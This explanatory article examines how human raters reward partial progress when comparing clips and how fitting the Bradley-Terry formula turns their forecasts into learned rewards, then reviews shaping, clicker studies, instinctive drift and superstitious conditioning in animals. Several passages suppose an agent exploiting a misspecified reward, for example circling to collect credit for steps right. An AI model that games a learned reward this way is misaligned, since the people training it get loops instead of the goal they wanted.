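# Why human evaluators reward partial progress and what it does to learned objectives

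## What does it mean to reward partial progress, and how do human judgements become an objective?

Rewarding partial progress means giving credit for behaviour that brings a learner closer to a goal without reaching it. Animal trainers do this on purpose, and people who judge the behaviour of AI systems do it even when nobody has asked them to. Engineers can turn those judgements into the objective that a system learns to pursue, so it matters exactly what the evaluators gave credit for.

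Suppose a person watches two short clips of a robot on a grid. The robot should reach a marked square as fast as it can, and it loses one point for every step. Each clip lasts two steps. The robot walks towards the square in one clip and away from it in the other, and it doesn't arrive in either. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use this pair as their opening illustration in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and suspect that most readers will prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer. The robot loses two points in both clips, so anyone who prefers one is judging by something other than the points lost.

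### States, rewards and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. A corridor of four squares in a row can illustrate its basic terms. An *agent*, which is whatever acts, stands on one square and can step left or right. The square it occupies is the *state*, and the step it takes is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always step right" or "toss a coin". The run ends when the agent reaches the goal, square 4. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and in this corridor it gives 10 for square 4 and 0 for the other three.

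The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects. If rewards were simply added up, an agent that took a thousand steps to enter square 4 would do as well as one that went straight there, since both would finish with 10. *Discounting* favors the faster agent by multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below one, here 0.9, for each step of delay. So 10 points one step away count as 9 now, and 10 points two steps away count as 8.1. Subtracting points for every step, as on the robot's grid, also rewards speed.

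The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. It depends on the policy, because an agent that acts badly afterwards can expect a lower return from the same state.

| Square | Reward | Value if the agent always steps right | Value if the agent tosses a coin at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.10 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.00 | 6.62 |
| 4 (goal) | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

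(An agent that tries to step left from square 1 stays where it is.)

Square 3 gives no reward, but it has a value of 9 to an agent that knows the way, only because of what lies next to it. If we block the passage between squares 3 and 4, the value of square 3 drops to zero, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A value is a forecast, so someone who is mistaken about the layout of the corridor, or about what the agent will do next, will get the values wrong even if they know exactly what the goal is.

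### Terminal and instrumental goals

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* contrasts extrinsic value with the value that something has "for its own sake". Writers on AI usually call something wanted for itself a *terminal goal*, and something wanted only because it leads to that goal an *instrumental goal*. Here, reaching square 4 is the terminal goal and reaching square 3 is an instrumental one.

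An observer can't always tell reward from value by watching someone's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes from what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, perhaps because she enjoys them more, or perhaps because she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it sees the same choice in both. Vegetables carry reward for Alice if she enjoys them, and only value if she eats them for her health. News that vegetables do nothing for health would separate the two cases, because it would give her a reason to switch only in the second. A record of past choices doesn't contain such a test unless someone has arranged one.

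In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares fragments of chess games and cares only about winning. That person will often choose the fragment in which the opponent's queen is captured. An agent should infer from these choices that winning matters and that capturing the queen tends to help. If it instead infers that capturing queens is the goal, it might give up a winning position to capture one.

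### From choices to an objective

An engineer can write down the reward function for a corridor task, but it is far from clear which function of a robot's sensor readings would reward it for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by showing people pairs of clips, asking which was better, and fitting a reward function to the answers. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

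In each round of the procedure, an agent follows its current policy in a simulated robot body or an Atari game. The software cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and picks pairs to show to a rater. Christiano and colleagues used several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This difference is a rough guide to which answers would be informative, and on some tasks the method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

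The rater picks the left or right clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. The software discards pairs the rater could not compare and stores each remaining pair in a database with a label. The label puts all its weight on the preferred clip or, for a tie, half on each.

Next comes the *reward model*, a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and puts out a number. At first the numbers mean nothing. Fitting adjusts them until they predict the raters' choices, and for that the engineers need a rule that leads from numbers to choices. This rule is the *preference model*. The standard one is a logistic formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the model's rewards over all the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The probability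 that the rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose the current reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted probability of choosing A is then $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

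Fitting penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, fitting adjusts the network to score B higher relative to A. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 per cent.

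The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so comparisons don't fully determine the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical treatment of the method, states the general rule that comparisons can identify only what affects differences in reward. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no prediction, but it can change what the agent should do. If every square of the corridor gives 5 more points, an agent starting in square 1 collects about 24 discounted points by walking to the goal, where the run ends, and 50 by never arriving. A constant shift does no harm in a task without endings. Christiano and colleagues had removed endings of this kind from their tasks, but they did so because an ending reveals information about what the task is.

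The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a real reward. As the policy improves, it produces new behaviour, and the software cuts new clips from it. All parts of the loop run at the same time. Raters judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest, so a habit of judgement that shows up in two-second clips affects everything the agent does.

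Engineers use the same method to train chatbots. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is commonly a language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course presents the Bradley-Terry formula as the "backbone of reward modeling".

### What the formula leaves out

Suppose two clips from the corridor both start in square 2. In clip A the agent steps right to square 3, and in clip B it steps left to square 1. Neither clip contains any reward, so under the true reward function both totals are zero and the formula gives a probability of 0.5. A rater who judged each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it, would have to guess.

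A rater who credits progress also considers the square where the clip ends. If the rater expects the agent to keep stepping right, they compare 9 with 7.29. The gap is 1.71, and the formula now gives clip A a probability of 0.85. If the rater expects coin tosses, they compare 6.62 with 3.86, and the probability rises to 0.94. The clips and the goal stay the same, and only the forecast changes. Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling people's choices with the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value that the rater assigns to the clip's last state.

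Counting only the rewards inside a clip can even favour the worse clip. In another grid example from Marklund and Van Roy, the robot loses one point in the first clip and two in the second, but the second takes it further towards a treasure. The standard formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the first clip. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, so a rater who summed rewards would favour the car that is about to crash.

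*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares the robot that walks towards its square with the robot that walks away. Both have a partial return of −2, but they differ in *regret*, which measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. The robot that approached has a regret of 0. The one that retreated has a regret of 4, because it wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Regret and bootstrapped return are rival accounts of how raters judge clips, but in both, the rater considers what could happen after the clip ends.

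These examples are constructed and rely on the reader's sense of what a person would choose. They matter because the assumption they challenge is widespread. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, still describe the partial-return formula as the one most of the literature assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says the formula remains in use because it makes a reward function simpler to learn and because a great deal of research already builds on it.

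One response is to tell raters to judge the way the formula assumes they do. Christiano and colleagues instructed their contractors to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This was easy to follow on several of the robot tasks, where the goal was to move right as fast as possible, because a clip shows how fast a robot is moving. It was harder in Enduro, a racing game in which the goal is to pass other cars, and raters tended to reward any progress towards passing.

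Another response is to show raters whole runs, so they have nothing to forecast. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses whole runs in its simulations because labels made by summing rewards over short clips do not match human judgements. However, a rating of a whole run gives little information about which part of it was good. Long runs also take up the rater's time, and Assmus and colleagues give the example of comparing hours of driving.

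Written reasoning raises the same problem. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people who assess an unfinished chain of reasoning imagine how it will continue. These evaluators may prefer a fragment that has earned no reward if they expect it to end well, and reverse the preference if they expect it to end badly.

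When a reward model is fitted to such choices with the standard formula, the rater's forecast is treated as reward, because the formula explains preferences only by reward. To reproduce a preference of 0.85 for the clip that ends in square 3, the fit can give square 3 a reward 1.71 higher than square 1, although their true rewards are equal. Sometimes no set of rewards for squares can reproduce the preference. Assmus and colleagues note that an evaluator would prefer an agent that is approaching the goal to one that is moving away, even when their average distance from it is the same. In the corridor, an agent that goes from square 1 to square 3 visits the same squares as one that goes from 3 to 1, so any rewards attached to squares add up to the same total for both. A reward model that also takes actions as input can still match the rater's choice by rewarding steps to the right. The rater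 wanted the agent in square 4 and didn't care about steps to the right, but the agent will be trained on the learned rewards, and some rewards of this kind let it gain reward by going round in circles.

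## What did behaviour analysts learn about training by small steps?

To teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, a trainer starts by giving it food just for facing the cupboard, much as a reward model might give points for steps to the right. Psychologists call this method *shaping*, which means rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour and raising the standard as the learner improves. Behaviour analysts, who study how the consequences of an act change how often it recurs, have used and measured shaping since the 1940s. They learned early that the trainer has to stop rewarding the first steps almost as soon as the animal has mastered them.

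### Shaping by hand

The psychologist B. F. Skinner became known in the 1930s for experiments in which rats pressed levers for food. Skinner built and adjusted the equipment, but the apparatus delivered the food, and nobody watched the rat to decide which movements to reward. Peterson (2004), in *A Day of Great Illumination*, finds the idea of successive approximation in Skinner's 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms*, though Skinner put it into practice only later. According to Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner gave the impression in a 1937 article that he had trained rats by hand to press a lever, but admitted some forty years later that he had only been sure it could be done.

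B. F. Skinner first tried training by small steps in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, with the graduate students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman. They wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley into toy pins. A pigeon may never do this unprompted, so a trainer who gave food only for a complete swipe could wait forever. The three men rewarded movements that came closer and closer to the swipe, and the bird learned to bowl. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), Skinner recalled that the result "amazed us", and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

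Skinner explained the method to readers of *Scientific American* in his 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*. According to Peterson, it was the first article to use the word "shaping" in print and the first to describe training with a clicker. Skinner also promised that anyone could teach a dog to dance in a single session, although he had probably never trained a dog.

Joseph Roddy, a sceptical writer for *LOOK* magazine, brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge how high she reached, and gave her meat for reaching higher and higher ones. Within 20 minutes she was running up the wall. Peterson thinks Skinner had some luck, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers. Skinner may also have been lucky with the stripes, which he meant only as a ruler for himself, because the photographs suggest that Agnes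 was jumping at them. Roddy would have got what he asked for whether Agnes had learned to jump high or to jump at stripes, so we can't tell from the demonstration which she had learned.

### The procedure

Skinner's instructions for the cupboard handle start with something the dog already does. If the dog is sitting still, the trainer rewards any movement. Once it is moving about, the trainer rewards it for turning towards the cupboard, and before long it faces that way most of the time. The trainer then gives food only when the dog moves nearer. After a minute or two it should be standing beside the cupboard, and the trainer starts rewarding any head movement that brings its nose closer to the handle. Skinner thought even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

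The *criterion* is the standard a response must meet to earn a reward at a given point in training. In this example, the criterion moves from any movement, to facing the cupboard, to approaching it, to bringing the nose near the handle. Each time the criterion moves, the trainer stops rewarding something that earned food a minute earlier. Behaviour analysts use the term *extinction* when a response gradually dies out because it no longer earns a reward. Skinner advised using extinction between tricks as well, so that before teaching the dog to dance, the trainer withholds rewards for touching the handle until the dog stops doing it.

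The reward for a step is therefore temporary, which makes shaping different from the reward functions described so far. The corridor's reward function always gives the same number for the same square, whereas a trainer's reward for facing the cupboard depends on how far the dog has got in its training. If someone fitted a fixed reward function to the trainer's decisions in the first minute, it would keep rewarding the dog for facing the cupboard after the trainer had stopped, until someone refitted it.

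People can also shape behaviour without meaning to. Skinner describes a busy mother who doesn't respond when her child calls quietly, but answers when the child raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume and starts to ignore that too, so the child has to call louder still. Like a trainer, she has raised the criterion step by step, but towards behaviour she doesn't want. Skinner recommends that she answer calls of an acceptable volume and never reward the annoying ones.

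### Why small steps work

Shaping depends on variation. An animal never makes exactly the same movement twice, so some attempts are closer to the target than others, and rewarding the closer ones makes them more common. The animal's behaviour then varies around a new average, and some attempts can now meet a higher criterion. Skinner called this selection by reinforcement. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* compares it with natural selection, since shaping doesn't require the animal to understand the trainer's goal, just as evolution doesn't require foresight.

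Raising the criterion also makes behaviour more varied. When an act stops bringing food, animals typically repeat it more forcefully at first, then try other things. The child in Skinner's example calls more loudly because the quiet call has failed. The variation gives the trainer new forms of behaviour to choose from, as long as the animal keeps trying.

If the criterion rises too fast, the animal gets no food for long stretches and extinction sets in. Skinner warned that a trainer who withholds food for too long while waiting for the dog to approach the cupboard may lose the facing response as well, and will have to retrain it. Raising the criterion too slowly wastes time and can also reduce variation, because an animal that gets food nearly every time for the same movement tends to settle into it. The trainer then has less variation to select from when the criterion finally rises, and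 the animal suddenly loses most of its food. Over a long training programme, rewards follow a sawtooth pattern, becoming plentiful, collapsing, and slowly recovering until the next rise.

### An exact rule for raising the criterion

Good trainers judge all this by eye, so two of them may train the same animal differently. John Platt developed a formal alternative in 1973. Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994), presented it to people who work in schools and clinics. Under a *percentile schedule*, the criterion is a rank among the learner's own recent attempts. The trainer chooses how many attempts to look back over, $m$, and what share of attempts should earn a reward, $w$. A new attempt earns a reward if it beats the one ranked $k$, counting up from the worst, where

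$$k = (m+1)(1-w)$$

The formula comes from counting gaps. If we rank $m$ past attempts from worst to best, the next one can fall into any of $m+1$ gaps: below the worst, between each neighbouring pair, or above the best. If the learner's performance isn't changing and the attempts are independent, each gap is equally likely. Nine past attempts leave ten gaps, so to reward 30 per cent of attempts, the trainer rewards those that fall into the top three gaps, above the seventh-worst past attempt. This is the rank the formula gives, $k = 10 \times 0.7 = 7$.

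Suppose a pupil's last nine spells of work lasted 3, 20, 6, 11, 5, 8, 15, 9 and 12 minutes, oldest first. The seventh-shortest is 12 minutes, so that is the criterion the next spell must exceed to guarantee a reward. If the next spell lasts 14 minutes, the pupil earns a reward, the 14 replaces the 3, which is the oldest, and the criterion rises to 14. If the pupil then works for only 4 minutes, the pupil earns no reward, the 4 replaces the 20, and the criterion falls back to 12. A spell that equals the criterion earns a reward with probability $w$.

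Under this percentile schedule, nobody has to decide when to raise or lower the standard, and the pupil can expect a reward for roughly three attempts in ten, however long they work. Rewarding only personal bests is much harsher, because a pupil who isn't improving has a one in ten chance of beating nine earlier attempts and a one in a hundred chance of beating 99. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* recommends percentile schedules to teachers partly because the usual systems, including personal bests, give so few rewards.

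The rule needs only an ordering, so it can also handle steps that differ in kind. Galbicka's example is a client with a developmental disability who is learning to drink through a straw. The steps, ranked from lowest to highest, are holding the glass, bringing it towards the mouth, holding the straw, putting it between the lips, and sucking. The rule assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when a learner's attempts go in cycles, although a longer list of past attempts helps. The rule also only requires an attempt to be better than earlier ones, so somebody still has to decide what counts as better and where the training should end.

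### Rats that worked harder for less food

A percentile schedule can hold the overall chance of a reward constant while changing which responses earn one. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, used such a schedule to test what the animals were responding to. They gave each of 30 rats two levers. A rat could press the left lever as often as it liked, and a single press on the right lever ended the trial. At first, one trial in three brought a food pellet, however many left presses the rat had made. Most of the rats made only about three left presses on average.

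The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses. A rat now got food if its run of presses was closer to 12 than two thirds of its recent runs on the same side of the target. One trial in three still brought food. Even a rat that pressed once on every trial would have been fed at that rate, because the program broke ties at random, giving food one time in three. Short runs therefore earned as much food per trial as long ones, with less time and effort.

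Even so, 29 of the 30 rats ended up making runs close to the target, and the group's average run rose to just over ten presses in about 20 sessions. Including the press on the right lever, the rats went from roughly 12 presses per pellet to roughly 33. They pressed faster, but seldom fast enough to make up for the longer runs, so most of them got food less often than before. One rat spent about 15 sessions pressing the left lever once per trial, the most profitable thing it could have done. Then its runs began to lengthen too, and its food supply fell by almost two thirds. The one exception among the 30 rats reached the target after ten sessions but later drifted back to short runs.

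Galbicka and colleagues mention similar results in more than 100 other animals, and take them as evidence against theories in which behaviour depends only on overall rates of reward. In reinforcement learning terms, a policy of single presses has the highest return per minute, but the rats moved away from it because food kept arriving after runs slightly longer than their recent ones. Shaping works on animals partly because they follow this local pattern of credit. A program that maximised its total reward would have stayed with single presses, so a credit scheme that works on rats may not work on such a program.

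Among the 26 rats in the experiment that reached at least half the target reasonably quickly, those whose runs had varied more beforehand tended to get there sooner (the correlation between variability and time taken was about −0.5). The link was less consistent at stricter standards. Variation seems to help an animal get started but to matter less for the fine adjustments near the end.

### What a click is for

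Skinner wrote that a delay of even one second between an act and its reward destroys much of the reward's effect, and it is hard to get food to a dog that quickly. The usual solution is a *conditioned reinforcer*, a signal that becomes rewarding because the trainer has paired it with food or another primary reward. Skinner suggested a toy "cricket" that makes a sharp click. The trainer sounds it, tosses a piece of food, waits half a minute and repeats. Once the dog turns to the feeding place as soon as it hears the click, the trainer can use the click to reward other behaviour. The pigeons in Skinner's laboratory had learned to respond in the same way to the noise of the food dispenser. He valued that noise because "it can follow a response instantly", in a line quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation.

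Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer whose books popularised the clicker, proposed that it speeds up training in several ways. In her account, as summarised in *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time* (Smith and Davis, 2008), the click is a conditioned reinforcer, so it is itself a reward. It also marks the exact moment of the act that earned the food and bridges the gap until the food arrives. We can partly separate these functions in tests, because a useful marker or bridge should make learning faster, while a click that is itself a reward should also keep a trained behaviour going for a while after the food stops.

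### Does the click speed up learning?

Smith and Davis used sausage to teach 35 basenjis, a breed of hunting dog, to touch a traffic cone with their noses in the dogs' own homes. Eighteen dogs heard a click about a second before the food reached the bowl, and the other 17 got only the food. The dogs that heard the click needed about 52 trials to learn the task and the others about 62, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second phase, which rewarded only every other touch on average, both groups needed 26 trials.

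Studies of horses had found similar results. Smith and Davis cite a 2002 experiment by McCall and Burgin in which a buzzer before the food did not affect how fast horses learned a new behaviour. *Function matters*, a 2018 review, describes a study of 60 horses by Williams and colleagues in which the horses that heard a click did not learn faster or keep responding longer after the food stopped.

In *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016) also compared clicks with praise. As described in *Function matters*, they taught 51 dogs to open a bread box by pushing up its handle with their muzzles. Before getting the food, some dogs heard a click, some heard a word of praise and some heard nothing. The groups did equally well when they then had to open a different box.

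The largest set of experiments is in *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021). It compared food alone, food after a click, and food after the made-up word "chee" in shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks, which were unlikely to have had any training. In the first task, a puppy that sat long enough three times in a row had to sit three seconds longer the next time, and one that failed twice in a row went back a step.

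| Task | Puppies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sit for longer and longer | 89 | Food alone did better than the spoken sound; the click came in between and did not differ reliably from either |
| Touch a cone while the trainer stands further and further away, up to 5.8 metres | 75 | No reliable difference |
| Touch only certain blocks in a row of five | 90 | No reliable difference |

The second and third tasks were the most likely to show a benefit from the clicker, because its supporters recommend it for work at a distance and for precise movements. These experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but might have missed a small advantage. In the first experiment, the trainer also threw a different treat across the pen after every attempt, successful or not, to get the puppy moving again. This may have made it less clear to the puppies in all the groups which behaviour was being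 rewarded.

Smith and Davis offer a simpler reason why the click adds so little. Some of their dogs watched the trainer's hand move towards the bowl, which may have signalled food just as a click would. Most of the trials also taught simple acts and gave food soon afterwards, when a marker or a bridge has least to add. In the laboratory, a signal can make a large difference when food is delayed. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a 2020 study of miniature pigs, cites an experiment in which rats had to wait five seconds for their food. With a signal during the wait, they learned to choose correctly in about 20 trials. Without one, they needed a median of 580. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, horses gained nothing from a click five seconds before food.

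Some trials do favour the click. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) trained 28 candidate detection dogs to find a target odour and alert their handlers to it, which is harder than touching a cone. The 14 dogs that heard a click finished the training phase sooner than the 14 that got the reward alone. Gilchrist and colleagues also mention a study in which dwarf goats did better with a signal, but *Function matters* notes that those goats heard a different tone after mistakes, which may explain the result. In the same survey of earlier work, piglets learned to fetch in fewer trials with a click than with a spoken signal, but then chose less accurately between objects. That study had no food-only group.

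The evidence suggests that a click adds little when the task is easy and the food comes promptly, but it may help when the task is hard or the food is late. Animals learn well by small steps with or without the click. The dogs that never heard one still learned to touch cones, open boxes and sit still.

### A click without food

In one more phase, Smith and Davis stopped giving the basenjis food but kept clicking for the dogs that were used to it, and counted how many trials passed before a dog ignored ten commands in a row. The dogs with no click gave up after about 26 trials, and those that still heard it after about 41. We would expect this if the click had become a reward in its own right, but Smith and Davis are careful about that conclusion, because the click may simply have made it harder for the dogs to notice that anything had changed. Williams and colleagues found no such effect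 in horses.

On either account, the effect wore off, and the dogs stopped touching the cone even though every touch still earned a click. A click stays effective only while it is paired with food, which is why Skinner told trainers to always follow the signal with food and to test it again before teaching anything new. This limits the damage from a misplaced click, because if a trainer clicks for the wrong thing and the food never comes, the dog eventually loses interest.

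A program trained on a learned reward function has no such protection. The scores are its only reward, so they serve as both the click and the food. Only new human judgements could make points for approaching a goal lose their effect.

### Where small steps broke down

Keller and Marian Breland went into business together training animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species, and the method usually succeeded. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described the cases in which it failed.

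For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. They first fed it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they added the box, the raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When they asked for two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, so the Brelands abandoned the display.

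Pigs learned a similar trick, carrying four or five large wooden coins to a piggy bank for each reward. They performed it eagerly at first but slowed down over weeks or months. A pig would drop the coin on the way, root at it with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day. The habit appeared in one pig after another, and making the pigs hungrier only strengthened it.

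The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. In the wild, pigs root for their food and raccoons rub and wash theirs, and these behaviours replaced the trained acts. Conditioning theory predicted the opposite, since the drift made the animals work harder and delayed their reward. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland (by then Bailey) recalls that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while critics within behaviour analysis thought the couple were abandoning the field. Skinner thought so too at first.

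Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) explained the drift by a different kind of learning, the kind that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food. In the Brelands' cases, things that had previously meant nothing to the animal began to trigger food-related behaviour before the food appeared. The trainer chose the coin as a step towards a finished trick, but because it regularly came before a meal, the pig began to treat it rather like food. The form of this behaviour, rooting or rubbing, comes from the animal's evolutionary history, which a reward model doesn't have. The case still shows that an intermediate step can start to attract behaviour that interferes with the result the step was meant to produce.

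In the Brelands' first example, they wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before it got its food. More than half of the birds began to scratch vigorously at the floor, and roughly another quarter took up other habits, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands changed their plans, added a four-note tune and exhibited a "dancing chicken", which could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day. They put the scratching down to instinct too, because chickens scratch before they eat. But they conceded that this was the one case Skinner's theory might explain, as superstitious conditioning, meaning that the food may have strengthened the scratching only because the bird happened to be scratching when the food came.

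## Can reward strengthen behaviour that does nothing for the goal?

Skinner proposed superstitious conditioning in 1948 to explain the odd habits of some pigeons, and psychologists have argued about it ever since. The argument matters to anyone who rewards individual steps towards a goal, because a reward can follow a useless act as closely as a useful one.

### Food on a clock

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes an experiment in which a pigeon, kept at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight, spent a few minutes a day in a cage. Every 15 seconds a clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

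Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

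Skinner's explanation relies on coincidence. The pigeon happens to be doing something when the food hopper appears, and the food makes it more likely to do the same thing again. If the next food comes before this effect fades, the bird will probably be repeating the act, which is then strengthened further. A short gap between meals helps because a pigeon is nearly always close to the hopper two seconds after eating, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage, so a second match is less likely. A long gap also leaves time for more repetitions that bring no food. Fifteen seconds worked very well and a minute much less well, although Skinner could extend the gap to two minutes once a bird had formed a habit.

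One of Skinner's pigeons began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, which changed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded each hop, then stopped the timed food deliveries. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping resumed when the food returned. After the hopping died out a second time, however, the returning food produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never reappeared. Skinner compared such habits to the rituals of card players and to a bowler twisting an arm and shoulder after releasing the ball.

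### A closer look at the pigeons

The hopping record is the only measurement in the otherwise descriptive article, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) measured far more in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They gave four pigeons free food, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds in another. An observer pressed a button for each kind of activity, so the researchers could plot what a bird was doing in each second between meals.

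Soon after a meal, each bird performed *interim activities*, such as circling or wing flapping, which differed from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Later it switched to a *terminal response*, which on the 12-second schedule began six to eight seconds after a meal and usually continued until the next one. All four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

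If food strengthens whatever comes just before it, the act most often paired with food should become the most common. In the first few sessions, when food arrived, three of the four birds most often had their heads in the feeder opening. Then they abruptly switched to pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions. It had not pecked in any earlier session, so there had been no pecking for food to strengthen by coincidence.

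Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the pigeons were mostly anticipating food. Pigeons peck at grain, and when grain comes at regular times, the passage of time can trigger pecking much as a signal made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They admitted that this explanation did not cover every case, because other laboratories had seen different habits last a long time. They also suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response. The hop was probably a terminal response, since the bird hopped faster as the meal approached.

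Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's 15-second interval again. In their first experiment, four birds behaved almost identically, and the pattern appeared within two sessions. After eating, they circled away from the feeder, then came back and stepped from side to side along its wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. This routine included several of the rituals Skinner described, but all the birds shared it. None of them pecked the wall, which Staddon and Simmelhag's account does not easily explain either.

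Timberlake and Lucas then tested the role of coincidence directly, using four pigeons for each test.

| Test | What we would expect if coincidence were the main cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then make the food free | The trained acts often coincide with food, so they persist | Both acts soon gave way to the shared routine |
| Stop the food for 12 sessions, then resume | A different habit may take over, as it did in Skinner's hopping bird | The same routine returned |
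| Give food as soon as the bird has spent three seconds by the feeder | Time spent by the feeder rises sharply | No consistent change |
| Withhold food if the bird stays by the feeder | The routine fails to develop | All four birds developed it; it later declined in three and continued in one |

Rewards still had some influence, since the birds that had learned to turn moved about more than the others, and losing food reduced the routine in most birds. But Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour came mainly from the way pigeons naturally look for food. When they put the feeder in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled around it, much as pigeons search the ground for seed. The bumping and stepping resemble the begging of young pigeons, although Timberlake and Lucas were less sure of that comparison.

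The behaviour that free food produces varies by species. In experiments reviewed by Ingvarsson and Fernandez, ring-necked doves act much like pigeons, while chickens do almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, so instinct better explains the dancing chickens.

### What is left of accidental reward

Skinner stood by the original observation. The B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes a passage from his book *Upon Further Reflection* (1987) in which he said that he had repeated the experiment many times, often in lectures, and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. It also quotes his suspicion that people challenged the result because it was such good evidence for the power of conditioning.

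Critics accept that free food can produce odd, repetitive behaviour that does nothing to bring more food. They dispute whether chance selects the behaviour, and the measurements support them on that point. The evidence is mixed for a more modest claim, that accidental rewards can maintain a habit an animal first learned by earning rewards. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, cite experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep an animal responding after the food became free. Ingvarsson and Fernandez reply that pigeons in many such experiments pecked less and less, often almost stopping. Some of the experiments also used coloured lights, which can trigger pecking even if pecking and food never coincide by chance.

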